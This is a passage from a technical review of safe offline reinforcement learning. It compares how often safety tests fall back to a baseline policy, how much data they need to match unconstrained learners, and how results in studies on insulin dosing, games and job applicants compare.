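With 500 trajectories, fallbacks cause 60% of the shortfall. With 2,000, the better candidate almost always passes, and 90% of the shortfall comes from the smaller training set. The safe method then performs like an unconstrained learner trained on a fifth of the data. To average 95% of the available gain, the unconstrained learner needs about 540 trajectories and the safe method needs about 2,750, roughly five times as many. Retraining on the whole log after a pass would close the gap, but the retrained policy would be untested.

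No amount of data removes a conflict between the constraint and the reward. In the regression problem from UMass Amherst, only the algorithm with the safety test has to keep its error above a lower limit, so its curve never meets that of least squares regression.

This permanent loss of performance can be small. For the Brazilian student records, UMass Amherst reports that the fairness constraint only slightly increased the squared error of the GPA predictions. Thomas and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they classified the same students' grades under five definitions of fairness. HCPI has no permanent loss if some policy beats the baseline, because its only constraint is on performance and the best policy satisfies it.

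### Average gain

When a method falls back, the old policy stays in use and the gain is zero. Therefore

average gain = solution rate × average gain when the method returns a policy.

Cho and colleagues compare safe methods by this average, which they call expected improvement. It should appear next to the solution rate, because very different methods can have the same average. A gain of 0.10 in one run out of ten and a gain of 0.01 in every run both average 0.01.

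For the fixed candidate with a gain of 0.05, the pass rates from the power formula give these averages:

| Trajectories in the log | Pass rate | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 0.011 |
| 500 | 64% | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 88% | 0.044 |
| 2,000 | 99% | 0.050 |

A learner that always deployed this candidate would gain 0.05 at every dataset size. With the safety test, the average gain approaches 0.05 but never reaches it, so the amount of data needed to match the untested learner depends on how close counts as a match. The safe method reaches 90% of the untested gain with about 1,070 trajectories, 95% with about 1,350 and 99% with about 1,970.

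This comparison favors the unconstrained learner because the candidate is always better than the baseline. Suppose instead that half of all candidates are better by 0.05 and half are worse by 0.05. Always deploying them gains nothing on average. With 100 trajectories, the test passes 23% of the good candidates and 0.6% of the bad ones, for an average gain of about 0.0055. The safe method therefore does better on average even though it falls back 88% of the time, and its advantage grows with more data.

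If three quarters of the candidates are good, deploying every candidate without a test gains 0.025 on average, and the safe method needs about 540 trajectories to match that. If nine tenths are good, the average gain without a test is 0.04, and the safe method needs about 1,030 trajectories to match it. A better search raises the number of trajectories needed because the test has fewer bad policies to block.

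The share of good candidates usually rises with the amount of data. With little data, an unconstrained learner can perform worse than a safe method because it deploys policies that fit noise. It can then overtake the safe method as the data grows, while the safety test is still rejecting good candidates. The two perform similarly once the log is large enough for both to deploy good policies.

The insulin experiment shows the early part of this pattern. The physician's policy had an expected return of −0.1116. The algorithm with the safety test never returned a policy that scored lower, but the learner without it sometimes did. In the third synthetic problem of Cho and colleagues, no cutoff beat the baseline, so the best possible gain was zero, and the safe methods could achieve that by falling back.

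### Results across studies

The table lists the dataset sizes from the experiments in earlier sections. A tilde marks an approximate value for a plotted curve, and a dash means the study gives no size.

| Study and task | δ | Bound | Solutions first appear | Solutions near-certain | Unconstrained learner matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, mountain car | 0.05 | Concentration inequality | Between 50 and 900 trajectories | 5,000 trajectories | — |
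| Thomas and colleagues, insulin | 0.05 | t-test | ~30 days | ~180 days | Returns plotted, no size stated |
| Thomas and colleagues, job applicants | 0.05 | t-test | Over half of runs by ~10,000 people | — | — |
| Thomas and colleagues, job applicants | 0.05 | Hoeffding | Over half of runs by ~300,000 people | — | — |
| UMass Amherst, regression | 0.1 per limit | t-test | Above 32 records | Never (levels off at ~80%) | Never |
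| Zorzi and colleagues, Chain World | 0.15 | t-test | 20 episodes or fewer | — | — |
| Zorzi and colleagues, Blackjack | 0.05 | t-test | ~5,000 episodes | — | — |
| Zorzi and colleagues, Foraging | 0.05 | t-test | By ~5,000 episodes | Not by 10,000 (~75%) | — |
| Cho and colleagues, job counseling | 0.01 to 0.20 | Hoeffding | Not by 25,000 people | Not by 25,000 people | — |
| Laroche and colleagues, gridworld | 0.9 | t-test | — | — | Slightly ahead on large logs |
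| Hu and colleagues, driving | 0.1 | Bootstrap | — | — | Ahead at the end of training |

The last column is nearly empty because most of these studies compared the safe method with the unconstrained learner on error rate, not average performance. The two studies in which a safe method outperformed the unconstrained learner are weak evidence about how much a strict test slows improvement. In the gridworld, HCPI ran at a confidence level of only 10%, so its test rejected few candidates. In the driving experiment, the method could collect new trajectories after every fallback, which a user with a fixed log cannot do.

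Sawarni and colleagues found that their method overtook another at about 1,000 people, but both methods had to pass a safety test, so this result doesn't show how much data it takes to match a learner without one.

The studies contain more evidence on the reverse question. For insulin, an unconstrained learner needs about 75 days of data to become as reliable as a safe method, and for Foraging it needs about 5,000 episodes.

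### Why the rows are hard to compare

The difficulty of each task depends partly on choices that Zorzi and colleagues made by hand. They set the required level in Blackjack so that exactly one of their four candidates would meet it. A slightly lower level would have given that candidate more room to pass, and perhaps made a second one acceptable. They also chose how to split the data between training and validation, with a ratio of 0.15 in Chain World and 0.55 in the other two games.

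The experiments also used different values of δ. The Chain World experiment used 0.15, divided among four candidates. By the normal approximation, a δ of 0.05 divided the same way would require about 1.6 times as many episodes for a 50% chance of passing the safety test.

Many of the dataset sizes are just the ones researchers happened to try. Zorzi and colleagues tested Blackjack with 1,000 and 5,000 episodes, so the algorithm might have started to return policies regularly anywhere between the two. The mountain car experiment jumped from 900 trajectories to 5,000. If two methods first succeed at neighboring tested sizes, the amounts of data they actually need could be almost equal or differ more than tenfold.

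Foraging's solution rate of about 75% comes from only 30 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 87%. The rate for each logging policy comes from only ten runs, so it is even less certain.

Zorzi and colleagues write that with 10,000 Blackjack episodes the algorithm picks a reliable policy "with a 100% chance (or it selects no policy)". The 100% figure can mislead because it means that every policy returned was reliable, not that the algorithm always returned one. The table therefore has a gap for this result.

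In UMass Amherst's experiment, each trial's larger datasets contain its smaller ones, so the first 32 records in a trial are the same at every size. This reduces the jumps between neighboring points on the curve, but it also carries chance errors from one point to the next. With 1,000 trials per size these errors are small, but the same design with 30 trials could produce a smooth but inaccurate curve.

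Cho and colleagues drew all their datasets of job seekers by resampling one trial, and they used the same trial to estimate the true gains, so any peculiarity of that trial affects every run. The resulting pass rates describe what would happen if the trial's participants were the whole population. Another trial of the same size could give different rates.

The unit of data varies most. A Chain World episode contains 200 decisions, a day in the insulin study contains one draw of the settings, and a job applicant is a single record with no importance weight. The counts in the table therefore cannot show which algorithm is more efficient; only a comparison on the same logs can, such as the one between the t-test and Hoeffding's inequality on job applicants.

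All the results in the table come from simulators or resampled records, so none of the studies counts fallbacks in a system in daily use. Thomas and colleagues call their applications proofs of principle and warn against deploying the learned policies as they are.

A working system could produce such counts quickly. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day to keep up with changing visitors. A company that added a safety test to this routine would have 365 outcomes after a year. These outcomes would not be independent, because each day's log would resemble the last. The company also would not know how many of the rejected candidates were better than the existing policy unless it tried some of them on a small share of visitors.

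### Two ways to count a fallback

Researchers disagree about whether a fallback is a success or a failure. Thomas and colleagues require an algorithm to satisfy the user's limit on errors, but only to attempt to maximize performance. A fallback therefore violates neither requirement. It means the evidence did not meet the user's standard.

This view is strongest when errors are severe and the baseline is tolerable. A patient who stays on a physician's settings for another month loses some blood sugar control, but next month's log may contain enough data for an improvement. Switching to a bad policy could cause a severe hypoglycemic episode, which more data cannot undo. Falling back is also right when no candidate is acceptable, as in the insulin experiment that did not allow high blood sugar to become more common.

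Other researchers treat a fallback as a missed benefit. Cho and colleagues write that with existing methods "too often they must revert to the baseline to maintain safety", and blame weak tests and poorly chosen candidates. Bastani and colleagues count every abstention as a false negative. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) makes a related criticism of RobinHood, the Seldonian algorithm for fair decisions. The paper argues that RobinHood's search method and high-probability guarantee make it hard to use on large, high-dimensional datasets and "might lead to severe performance and fairness trade-offs".

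The objection about large datasets concerns computation more than statistics, because the amount a safety test subtracts shrinks as the dataset grows. The concern about trade-offs is more serious when the existing policy is harmful, because every fallback prolongs the harm. If a bank's current lending rule discriminates and the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", the bank keeps discriminating, yet the algorithm's error rate is still zero. The same applies to a patient whose current settings give far too little insulin.

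Researchers can't settle this dispute by counting fallbacks, because the total includes both fallbacks that block a worse policy and fallbacks that block a better one. In the example where half the candidates are good, 56% of the fallbacks at 100 trajectories block a worse policy and 44% block a better one. If all the candidates were good, every fallback would be a missed improvement. In a simulator, researchers can report the two kinds separately.

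The label "false negative" also suits some methods better than others. The algorithms Bastani and colleagues study can return "0", so an abstention always means they failed to reach an available answer. HCPI cannot return "0", so when its candidate is worse than the baseline, "No Solution Found" is the correct result and should not be counted as a false negative.

Whether the test is worth the improvements it misses depends on how much more a loss matters than an equal gain. Suppose nine out of ten candidates are better than the baseline by 0.05 and the tenth is worse by 0.05. With 100 trajectories, testing beats always deploying only if the user gives losses at least seven times the weight of gains. With 1,000 trajectories, a weight of about 1.1 is enough. A user who gives losses twice the weight of gains should prefer the test once there are about 730 trajectories. A weight of seven would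 be hard to justify for advertising clicks but might be too low for hypoglycemia.

The loss from a fallback also depends on how long the policy will be in use. Suppose a clinic expects 10,000 trajectories in total, has one fixed candidate with a gain of 0.05, and can run the test only once. Waiting makes the test less likely to reject the candidate for good, but leaves fewer patients to benefit. The best time to test is after about 1,400 trajectories, which gives the clinic on average 82% of the gain from deploying the candidate immediately. If the clinic expects only 2,000 trajectories, the best time is after about 670, and the average falls to half.
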